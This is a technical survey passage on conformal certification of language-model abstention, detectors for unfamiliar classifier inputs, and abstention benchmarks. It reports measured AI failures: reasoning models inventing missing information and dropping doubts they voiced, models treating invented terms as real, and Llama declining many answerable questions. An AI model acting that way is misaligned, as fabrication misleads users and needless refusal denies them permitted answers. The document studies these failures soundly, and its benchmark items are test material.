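With no errors, the upper bound u on the error rate is 11.3% for 25 answers and 9.8% for 29, so a certificate at 10% needs at least 29 error-free answers. Testing many thresholds also raises the chance that one passes by luck. To prevent this, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) starts with the strictest threshold, moves towards looser ones and stops at the first failure.

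### The abstention floor

If a system makes too many errors, even a perfect abstention rule must decline a minimum share of queries. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers everything, α the target for selective risk and p the share of queries it answers. Errors among the answered queries make up at most αp of all queries. Errors among the declined queries make up at most 1 − p, which would mean that every declined query would have gone wrong. Together these are all the errors, so

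μ ≤ αp + (1 − p),

and therefore

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

Kotte applies this to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model, which had an error rate of 24% when picking out names in news text. To reach a target error rate of 10% among answered queries, the model must decline at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of all queries. If each answer is either right or wrong, the model would get 216 of 900 queries wrong. A perfect rule declines 140 of those 216, leaving 76 errors among 760 answers, or 10%. If the target applied to wrong answers as a share of all queries, the floor would be μ − α, or 14%.

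The system can reach the floor only if its score separates wrong answers from right ones. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the error rate among answered queries stays at 24% at every threshold, and the system can meet the target only by declining everything. A better score can bring the share of declined queries down from 100% towards the floor of 15.6%. To lower the floor, the model must make fewer errors. The smallest Qwen2.5 model in the study, with 3 billion parameters, had an error rate of 42% on the same task and a floor of 35.6%. When answers can be partly wrong, a system may miss the floor even if it ranks its answers perfectly. In Kotte's example, errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 0.25, so the floor is one third, but the system must decline half of the queries.

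Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. The most powerful of three statistical methods certified only 80, all of which met their targets on test data. Merging several scores into one raised AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks answers, by an average of only 0.004 and didn't lead to any certifications that a single score had not achieved.

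### Averages and groups

An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 5% of a system's answers to easy questions are wrong and 30% of its answers to hard questions are wrong. Its overall selective risk is 10% when a fifth of its answers are to hard questions and 17.5% when half are.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using school science questions and a target error rate of 10%. They calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mixture that was half hard and only 17% easy. The table shows how often the test error rate exceeded the target over 500 random splits of the data.

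| Model | One threshold for all questions | One threshold per difficulty level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by each model's own confidence, which might have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still exceeded the target in 31–39% of trials, compared with 2–7% for separate thresholds.

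The single threshold also exceeded the target in 9–11% of trials where the mixture did not change, although the certificate allows only 5%. Chance variation in the test questions and the way Salem and colleagues choose the threshold are more likely causes than the small calibration set they blame, since a small set should make the limit more cautious. They test 100 candidate thresholds and take the loosest that passes, even if a stricter one failed.

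Guarantees for groups reduce coverage. With no change in the mixture, a method from Salem and colleagues that certifies all groups at once reduced Qwen's coverage from 85% to 48% and Gemma's from 29% to 8%. Each group also needs its own labelled cases, and more of them as the number of groups grows. With five groups and a 5% chance of any false certificate, each certificate must hold with 99% confidence, which requires at least 44 answers without an error, instead of the 29 needed at 95%. Group thresholds protect only the groups that someone has defined. If the hard questions become harder, their threshold will be out of date too.

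### When the data change

Statisticians often measure a change in data by the total variation distance d, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new sources. So if the probability that the system answers and is wrong is at most α on data like the calibration set, it is at most α + d on the new data. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) states the equivalent bound for prediction sets and describes d as impractical to estimate without knowing the probability densities of both sources.

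The next table applies the bound to a system with a target of 10 wrong answers per 100 queries, assuming that the system still answers 40 of every 100 queries after the change.

| Distance d | Wrong answers per 100 queries, at most | Selective risk, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 15 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 40 | 100% |

At a distance of 0.3, the bound allows every answer to be wrong. The distance is 0.3 if 30% of queries are of a kind that never occurred before and the rest are unchanged.

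The bound describes the worst case, and the actual error rate may be much lower. In Salem and colleagues' test, the change in mixture amounts to a distance of about 0.17, for which the bound allows 27 wrong answers per 100 queries, but on average only 9.9% of Qwen's answers were wrong.

Two papers give tighter bounds. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) lets the operator give less weight to calibration cases that probably differ from the new one, such as old cases, and bounds the loss by a weighted sum of distances. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is often much smaller. In one of its examples, the older bound's allowance for error grows to 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1, while the new bound still supports a 90% guarantee. The operator must still know roughly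 how large the change is.

Kotte tested six models with thresholds that had been set on a different dataset. The models applied thresholds from news text to social media posts or Wikipedia, and thresholds from trivia questions to questions people had typed into Google. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 runs, and in the other two the models answered almost nothing. The smallest Qwen model had an error rate of 52% on social media posts, barely below the 53% it would have had with no abstentions.

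These tests were hard. The models' error rates on the new data were 40% to 84%, so meeting the target would have required declining 33% to 82% of queries. Kotte also found that models rarely qualified for a certificate at 10% on such tasks even when the dataset didn't change, so most of the runs probably used a threshold that never had a valid certificate. The runs are good evidence that thresholds don't transfer, but weaker evidence about how often a valid certificate fails.

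### Who marks the answers

A certificate can also mislead when the data have not changed, because it counts only the errors marked in the calibration labels. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Test designers usually mark a query correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one sample database, but two queries with different meanings can match by coincidence. For example, a search for customers in Paris and one for customers in France return the same list if all the French customers in the sample live in Paris.

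The system in this study generates 50 queries per question and groups those that return the same result. It answers with a query from the largest group if that group is large enough. Liu and colleagues calibrated it to give wrong answers to at most 10% of questions. Two SQL experts, who did not see the automatic marks, then judged the answers of two models and found that the models had answered 20.0% and 17.2% of questions incorrectly.

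Stricter automatic marking did not solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues required answers to match on several databases, the measured error rates of four models were 3 to 10 points higher than those previously reported. But for the two models that experts judged, 15–18% of the answers that passed the stricter test were wrong, and only about 36% of the answers that failed it were wrong.

Random marking mistakes are less dangerous than lenient marking. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels, Qwen's coverage fell from 85% to 9% and no trial exceeded the target. Most of Qwen's answers are right, so random flips mainly mark right answers as wrong and make the system look worse than it is. Lenient marking hides real errors, which can't be detected from the calibration set. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore checked 100 answers by hand for each set of questions.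 The automatic marking made four mistakes on the set with longer answers, so they allow for a true error rate up to five points above the measured one.

### Feedback, recalibration and refusal

Defenders of conformal methods reply that operators need not keep an old threshold. They can, for example, adjust it after each answer, though this requires someone to grade the system's answers. Kotte tried this on the same 16 transfers and again found 14 failures. However, the update as Kotte writes it lowers the threshold after errors, which makes the system answer more. The results are consistent with this mistake, since in 14 runs the system declined either less than a fifth of queries or at least three quarters. The failures are therefore weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general. Even a correct version would limit wrong answers only as a share of all queries.

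Kotte's second method requires every query to be graded, including those the system declined. For each threshold, a monitor keeps an upper limit on the error rate among all past queries that scored above that threshold, and the system uses only thresholds whose limit is within the target. The method stayed within the target in all 16 transfers. On data where the target was achievable, it answered 65–97% of queries.

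Kotte argues that marks on answered queries alone cannot provide such a guarantee. An adversary could make the first answer wrong, which would put the error rate so far at 100%. But the same adversary would defeat the monitor with full feedback, which must also decide before the mark arrives. That monitor's limits describe past queries, so its success is an experimental result, not a guarantee against every possible change. It does have the advantage of being able to learn about new data without answering first. Where people handle the declined queries, their work supplies part of the feedback, but someone must still check the system's answers.

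Recalibration needs a new batch of labelled cases after each change, including a change to the system itself. When Salem and colleagues added a request for step-by-step reasoning to Qwen's prompt, its selective risk at the old threshold rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold lowered the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. To see how many labels recalibration takes, they moved Llama from one set of multiple-choice questions to another. Llama answered none of the questions with 25 labelled cases from the new set, 28% with 50, and 70% with 500.

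Chen and Li recalibrated a mathematics model on a few hundred problems from a harder source, and the share of problems for which it submitted a wrong answer fell from 30.3% to 5.8%. The model then submitted answers to only about 22% of problems, so roughly a quarter of those answers were still wrong.

Operators can use alarms that need no labels to decide when to recalibrate. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested such alarms on models that choose from a fixed list of options. One alarm compares how often the model has recently picked each option with how often it usually does. It detected 95–99% of changes in the mix of correct options that alarms based on confidence or on the inputs missed. But a change in these frequencies may not mean the error rate has risen, and a new certificate still requires labels. Saeed and colleagues write that no guarantee is possible for unseen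 shifts. In their tests on changed data, a certified threshold on a learned risk score exceeded its 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 cases, compared with 5 to 15 for a threshold on the model's highest probability.

If the mix of queries changes but their correct answers stay the same, the operator can reweight the old calibration cases, so that a kind of query that has become twice as common counts double. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee if the weights are known. In practice the operator must estimate the weights from unlabelled new queries, and no weight helps with a kind of query that is missing from the calibration set.

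*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines certification when the weights are uncertain. The paper requires a certificate to guarantee a minimum coverage as well as a maximum selective risk, since a system could otherwise meet the risk limit by declining nearly every query. It proves that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no amount of data can achieve what is possible with known weights. Its practical method assumes that the operator has divided queries into groups in advance and that only the groups' shares change. The method uses labelled old cases and unlabelled new queries, and issues no certificate when the evidence is too weak.

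They compared methods in 1,024 settings. Their approach certified 583 settings with known weights but only 8 with estimated weights, with no violations in either case. Three methods that lack the joint guarantee showed statistically clear violations in 40, 108 and 662 settings. The practical method also did not certify a move from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories. This result required no labelled news questions, so an operator would have been warned before the system answered any.

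## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs to classifiers

A certificate for abstention covers a whole stream of queries, but a classifier may receive a single unfamiliar picture. Researchers have therefore looked for a score that a system can compute for each input, with a low score for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary classifier needs such a score because it has no output for "none of these".

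### Softmax as a closed-world assumption

A neural network that classifies pictures computes one number, called a logit, for each label it knows. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a network is trained to distinguish only cats from dogs, and it outputs a logit of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" on some picture. Softmax then gives "cat" a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + e¹), or 98%, even if the picture shows an airplane. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −5 and −9 also give 98%.

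A model that estimates how likely each class is to produce a given picture has the same problem. Suppose cat pictures typically have a likelihood of about 10⁻³ under the model's description of cats, and dog pictures have about the same likelihood under its description of dogs. A new picture has a likelihood of 10⁻⁹ for cats and 2×10⁻¹¹ for dogs, so it fits neither class. If cats and dogs are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a probability for "cat" of 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁹ + 2×10⁻¹¹), which is again 98%, because the result depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods and not on how low both are.

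In both cases the calculation treats the list of labels as complete, so evidence against "dog" becomes evidence for "cat". Diers and Pigorsch (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* that the class probabilities must be false when the picture shows neither animal.

Adding a third possibility changes the result. If 1% of pictures show something else, and the likelihood of this picture among them is 10⁻⁶, the probability of "cat" falls to about 5%. But the designer would have to know both figures, which describe pictures the designer has never seen.

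### The main detectors

Most of the standard detectors date from 2016 to 2022. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the simplest in 2016, the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = max_k p(k | x).

Experiments have found that neural networks tend to be less confident about pictures from classes they weren't trained on. A detector that rejects low-confidence inputs would still accept an airplane that the network classified as a cat with 98% confidence.

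The energy score, from 2020, uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards:

s(x) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits is 5.02 for logits of 5 and 1, but −4.98 for logits of −5 and −9. However, ordinary training does not require this number to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, because adding the same amount to all the logits for a picture leaves the training loss unchanged.

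Other detectors use the network's features, usually the numbers in the layer just before the logits. Let e(x) be the features of input x, μ_c the average features of class c in the training data, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how features vary together within a class. The Mahalanobis score is

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.

If the features are uncorrelated, the squared distance from a class average is the sum of the squared distances on each feature, measured in standard deviations. A picture two standard deviations away on each of two features has a squared distance of 8, and its score is −8 if no other class is closer.

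Developers can also change the training. In outlier exposure, they train the network on example outliers and teach it to spread its probability evenly over the K known labels. The loss is

average loss on familiar examples + α × average cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and p(· | x′) on outliers x′,

where α sets the weight of the outliers. Diers and Pigorsch used pictures of food as outliers, relying on earlier findings that networks trained on some outliers also detect others.

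An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Its total uncertainty has two parts:

H(average p) = average H(p) + disagreement,

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If two networks both give 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", all the uncertainty lies in the first part. If one is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the total is the same, but it all comes from disagreement. Supporters of ensembles expected disagreement to grow as inputs moved away from the training data.

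Density models ignore labels and estimate p(x), how probable an input is under the training distribution. By 2019, researchers had found density models that gave some unfamiliar pictures higher likelihoods than familiar ones, even though estimating p(x) seems like the most direct way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Adding "none of these"

Open-set recognition tries to drop the assumption that every input belongs to a known class by letting the system answer "unknown". OpenMax (2016) moves part of the known classes' scores to an extra "unknown" class when an input is far from those classes' typical examples. Another approach trains the network with an extra class of miscellaneous images.

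In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on keyboards, porcupines and a third class containing cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly placed bottles and cans in the third class, because they resemble cups, but it often failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. It had learned to recognize the appearance of cups and skyscrapers rather than anything that was neither a keyboard nor a porcupine. An extra class works if its training examples represent the unfamiliar inputs the classifier will later receive, but Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic for applications such as self-driving cars.

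OpenMax has not done well in recent comparisons either. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) mixed familiar and unfamiliar pictures and counted an answer as right only if the picture was familiar and the label correct. Used alone, OpenMax did worse than the maximum softmax probability on both image collections, whether the unfamiliar pictures were similar to the known classes or very different.

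### What the detectors measure

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not fix these detectors, because the detectors do not measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Feature distance measures how unusual the network's internal description of an input is. Softmax probabilities and related scores measure how uncertain the network is about which known label applies.

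In their simplest demonstration, they trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. After it reached 95% accuracy, they showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the features the network computed for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Scores based on logits can't recover the difference, since the network computes the logits from the same features. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks.

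Training on three labels does little to make a network learn detailed features, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. For each network and each unfamiliar dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the network's features for both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, then tested it on new pictures from both sources. Even with this training data, which a real detector never has, the oracle could not clearly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from other categories chosen to be close to the familiar ones.

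The claim that the oracle's remaining error is irreducible for any detector using these features is too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If unfamiliar inputs surrounded the familiar ones, the Mahalanobis score could separate them even though the oracle could not. The oracle is still a useful benchmark because it outperformed the detectors on these datasets.

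Most of the remaining gap comes from features that are irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the features of familiar and unfamiliar pictures vary, then kept the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions differed from one unfamiliar dataset to another, so a designer who doesn't know what inputs will arrive can't tell which features to keep. For example, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for textures and for iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of natural species.

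Scores based on confidence fail for a different reason. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so a network may reasonably give no single label a high probability. The AUROC for separating these familiar pictures from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were often confident about pictures of striped textures, and confidence scores separated these from familiar pictures no better than chance. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

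Li and colleagues report a similar failure for text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted 95–96% of sentence pairs written about image captions when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar pairs. This is weaker evidence of harm than the dog example because the caption pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so the model may have judged many of them correctly.

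### Why the usual remedies fall short

Combining feature distance with confidence helped on textures but gave no consistent advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Outlier exposure helped a network trained on small photographs detect most new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used as outliers. The method also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of known classes whose appearance had changed. Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of inputs also makes it unsure about some it could have classified.

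Ensembles become worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as familiar training data accumulate, because the networks that fit the data become more alike and disagree less. With unlimited familiar data, they would not disagree at all, even on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a method that approximates an ensemble. As they added training data for airplanes, dogs and trucks, its detection worsened and approached that of a single network.

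Even a perfect density model isn't enough to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. By Bayes' rule, whether an input comes from elsewhere depends on the ratio p(x | elsewhere)/p(x), and a density model supplies only the denominator. In one example, familiar numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar numbers follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the familiar numbers gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly puts their mean far below zero gives about 0.92, because it assigns lower density to larger numbers, and the unfamiliar numbers tend to be larger. Li and colleagues found the same effect in real image features. As they made a density model fit the familiar data less well, its detection of ImageNet-OOD images steadily improved.

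Scaling improves detection, but slowly. Even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network trained on internet images, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best detector did worse than the oracle. Some smaller networks improved suddenly on this test after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, but the ImageNet-OOD pictures come from that larger collection, so they were no longer unfamiliar to those networks. Broad pretraining may still be sensible, since it leaves fewer things unfamiliar.

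In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found the same gap in 19 other settings with documents, text and images. A classifier trained with labelled unfamiliar examples separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. For one newsgroup about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 0.88 and the detectors only 0.51 to 0.60.

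Balachandran also shows that a benchmark error can cause a poor score. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 at recognizing memos as unfamiliar documents, far worse than guessing. The test had labelled memos as unfamiliar although the network had trained on them, so it penalized the detector for correctly treating them as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard benchmark pairs flagged only one, which is hard for other reasons, so this mistake probably doesn't explain the results of Li and colleagues.

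### Where detection works

The evidence for detection is strongest when unfamiliar inputs differ greatly from familiar ones. Researchers call such inputs "far" and those from closely related classes "near". *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, for networks trained on small pictures of objects, the energy score detected one set of cropped scenes with an AUROC of 0.99. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar pictures, it wrongly accepted 5% of these scenes and 41% of those in another set, Places365.

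Papers differ on which unfamiliar inputs they label "near" and which "far". With ImageNet as the familiar data, *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) counts the OpenImage-O dataset as near, while *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) counts it as far. Inputs that look more different also aren't always easier to detect. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), ink marks were easier to detect when they resembled the part of the picture the network relied on. One feature-based detector had an AUROC of 0.82 for marks that resembled that part and 0.56 for marks that did not. With colour charts in place of ink, the difference was under two percentage points for the feature-based detectors. A detector has little information about a mark that the network ignores, but such a mark may also do no harm to the network's answer.

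Vision-language models offer a new way to represent "none of these". CLIP, the best known, learned from pictures and their captions to place both in the same feature space, so a picture of a cat lies close to the words "a photo of a cat". A detector can therefore compare a picture with both the known labels and phrases such as "an unrelated object". If the scaled similarities are 5 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 7 for "an unrelated object", softmax gives "cat" a probability of 12%, compared with 98% without the extra phrase.

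Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, found that detectors based on vision-language models do better than detectors based on pictures alone. They attribute this to the meaning that captions add. An image-only network may fail to separate a new kind of object from familiar ones that look similar, while CLIP can match it to words for something else. Adding noise to the pictures made little difference, but rewording the phrases that the detectors compare them with had a large effect. These phrases partly express the assumption about which inputs are familiar, so an engineer can read and dispute it, but two phrasings that mean the same to a person may give different results.

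*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that MCM, which compares pictures only with the known labels, had an average AUROC of 0.908 over four unfamiliar datasets when ImageNet was the familiar data. NegLabel, which adds labels for other things, reached 0.948 on the same four datasets in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026), though part of the difference may come from testing it with a larger version of CLIP. At the usual threshold, NegLabel accepted only 1.1% of the iNaturalist pictures as familiar, but 40% of the textures. Using a multimodal language model to detect unfamiliar pictures has added little so far. In *Vision Also You Need* (2026), one such method improved AUROC on ImageNet by at most 0.003 over an earlier method.

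These gains depend on CLIP having learned about the subject. *COOkeD* (2025) tested five CLIP-based methods and found a wide gap in performance between near and far inputs for all of them. When textures were the familiar data, none exceeded an AUROC of 0.70 on near inputs, and adding phrases for unfamiliar things often worsened the results. Adding a classifier trained on the familiar data narrowed the gap. On an almond task in *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million images, CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialized ones.

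The pattern fits the theorems of Fang and colleagues, who conclude that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, but that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Krumpl and colleagues support the second point with tests of 21 detectors on 56 networks, which had the same design and training images but different training methods. The kind of unfamiliar data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of network and detector for another 21%. More accurate networks were better at detection, as earlier researchers had often found, but only up to the accuracy of the standard network, about 76%. Beyond that, detection became slightly worse on average, and some detectors that did very well on the standard network declined sharply.

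### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Some researchers think that the target itself is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right,

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. They argue that a monitor should reject inputs outside this set, whatever their source. For example, a network that classified 94% of ordinary test pictures correctly still got 80% right after they increased the brightness. A perfect detector of brightened pictures would reject all of those correct answers.

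Even a perfect novelty detector would miss a classifier's errors on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector by using the true labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar". In tests with new classes, it typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and it did worse on altered pictures. Six real monitors also ranked differently when the researchers scored them on detecting errors instead of novelty.

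Krumpl and colleagues measured how far the two goals can diverge. The table gives average AUROCs for three detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector measures an input's distance to the closest training examples in feature space, and GRAM compares statistics from many layers of the network.

| Detector | Right from wrong answers on familiar pictures | Rightly classified familiar from unfamiliar pictures | Wrongly classified familiar from unfamiliar pictures |
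|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM looks best for detecting novelty, because it recognizes familiar pictures equally well whether or not the network classifies them correctly. But it is no better than chance at finding the network's mistakes. The maximum softmax probability's low score of 0.68 matters only for detecting novelty, because a system that should answer only within its competence ought to reject both misclassified and unfamiliar pictures and doesn't need to tell them apart.

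This argument answers part of the critique by Li and colleagues, because it makes detecting a harmless change of brightness, or a caption pair that BART judges correctly, less important. It doesn't solve the problem with the dogs. A network trained to recognize only airplanes, cats and trucks misclassifies every dog, as it does any input from a new class, so the detector still needs features that training didn't require the network to learn.

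Designers of safety-critical systems have adopted the idea of detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) includes it in a scheme for aircraft that use cameras to land. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a related check, which discards an estimate if the network's internal representation of the picture lacks the features the estimate normally relies on. This could catch a picture that looks valid and produces a confident output for the wrong reasons, but having the right features doesn't guarantee a right answer.

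One score rarely measures both familiarity and confidence in the label well, so Li, Sha and colleagues accept an answer only if it passes a separate threshold for each. On ImageNet, using the Mahalanobis score alongside the maximum softmax probability reduced the selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, from 9.8% to 7.7% when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the training pictures. When they were similar, the risk fell only from 24.1% to 22.6%. These figures are optimistic because the calculation uses the test data to pick the best pair of thresholds for each level of coverage.

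In practice, an operator has to set the thresholds in advance. Li, Sha and colleagues tested this with a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They chose thresholds using photographs from other categories as the unfamiliar examples, then tested on handwritten digits. Using two thresholds gave an F1 score of 26.0, compared with 24.4 for a threshold on confidence alone. Choosing the two thresholds on the digits themselves would have raised the F1 score to 31.9.

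## Tests of whether language models abstain when they should

A chatbot can decline a question in its reply, so researchers can test whether it abstains without building a separate detector. They ask questions that it shouldn't answer and count how often it answers anyway. They also need questions it should answer, to check whether it abstains too often.

### Questions without a definite answer

AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets by Kirichenko and colleagues, contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions. They include unsolved problems, false premises, outdated facts, matters of opinion and questions with missing information. To create some of the questions with missing information, Kirichenko and colleagues took maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A small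 language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

The 20 models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model did abstain, ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with unknowable answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference to average recall, which was similar for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

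The best-known finding is that reasoning training can make models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were trained from. Abstention recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower even on maths. These models often invented information that the question left out, and some expressed doubt while working through a problem but omitted it from the final answer. With more room to reason, s1.1 got more answerable questions right, but its recall stayed flat or fell. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. A standing instruction that described when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model.

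Recall does not measure over-abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, but focused on recall because precision was generally high. Precision was lower when programmers for Inspect Evals, an open collection of AI tests hosted by the UK government, re-implemented the benchmark and ran Llama 3.1 8B on a sample of about 2,100 questions. The model's recall was 66% and its precision 54%, so nearly half of its abstentions were on answerable questions.

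Later models have done better on some parts of the test. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores from May 2026 on unanswerable maths problems. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 67.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 both had 62.3%, all with a precision of 100%. All three models therefore still answered about a third of the unanswerable problems. The recall percentages correspond to 36 and 33 problems out of 53, so the sample was probably small and GPT-5.2's lead may be only three problems.

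Scores on outdated facts are harder to interpret. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* reports recall of 73.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.6% for Gemini 3. A question belongs in this part of the test only if its answer changed after the model's training data ended. The benchmark's standard files cover changes between October and December 2024, so anyone testing a newer model has to replace them. Otherwise, the test penalizes a model for giving a new answer it has learned.

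### Invented terms

Another way to be sure that a model lacks a fact is to ask about something that doesn't exist. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 such concepts by recombining parts of real names. For example, they turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and made "Battle for Wagner" by joining the beginning of one historical name to the end of another. They kept only combinations that never appeared in Dolma, a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Any reply that treats the concept as real counts as a hallucination.

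Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, six small ones on the full set and the others on parts of it. The six had an error rate of 16.2% when asked whether a concept existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant. The wording of the second question assumes that the concept exists, and a model that accepts this assumption has no reason to abstain. The table shows error rates for invented technical terms.

| Model | "Does X exist?" | "What does X mean?" | "Where was X discovered?" |
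|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 16% |

GPT-OSS rarely accepted an invented term when asked directly whether it existed, but usually named a place when asked where it was discovered. A system could therefore catch some errors by first asking the model whether the thing exists. This would help less with Gemma, which wrongly confirmed a third of the terms. Llama made fewer errors on places than on existence.

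Among the six models tested on everything, overall error rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so part of their advantage came from abstaining more in general. Some abstentions on real concepts may have been justified, because a question such as where a branch of chemistry "took place" may have no sensible answer. Jung and Gonen found that models often declined such questions while still treating the concept as real.

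Neither size nor specialization reliably helped. Qwen 3 improved up to 14 billion parameters but got worse at 32 billion. MedGemma, a medical model, had a 47% error rate on invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model it came from. But a legal model did worse on legal terms than its general counterpart. GPT-OSS made fewer errors with medium reasoning than with low, contrary to the pattern in AbstentionBench. That comparison excludes replies that ran past the length limit before reaching an answer, which were common at the medium setting.

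An abstention may itself contain errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false claims about related concepts in 11 of them.

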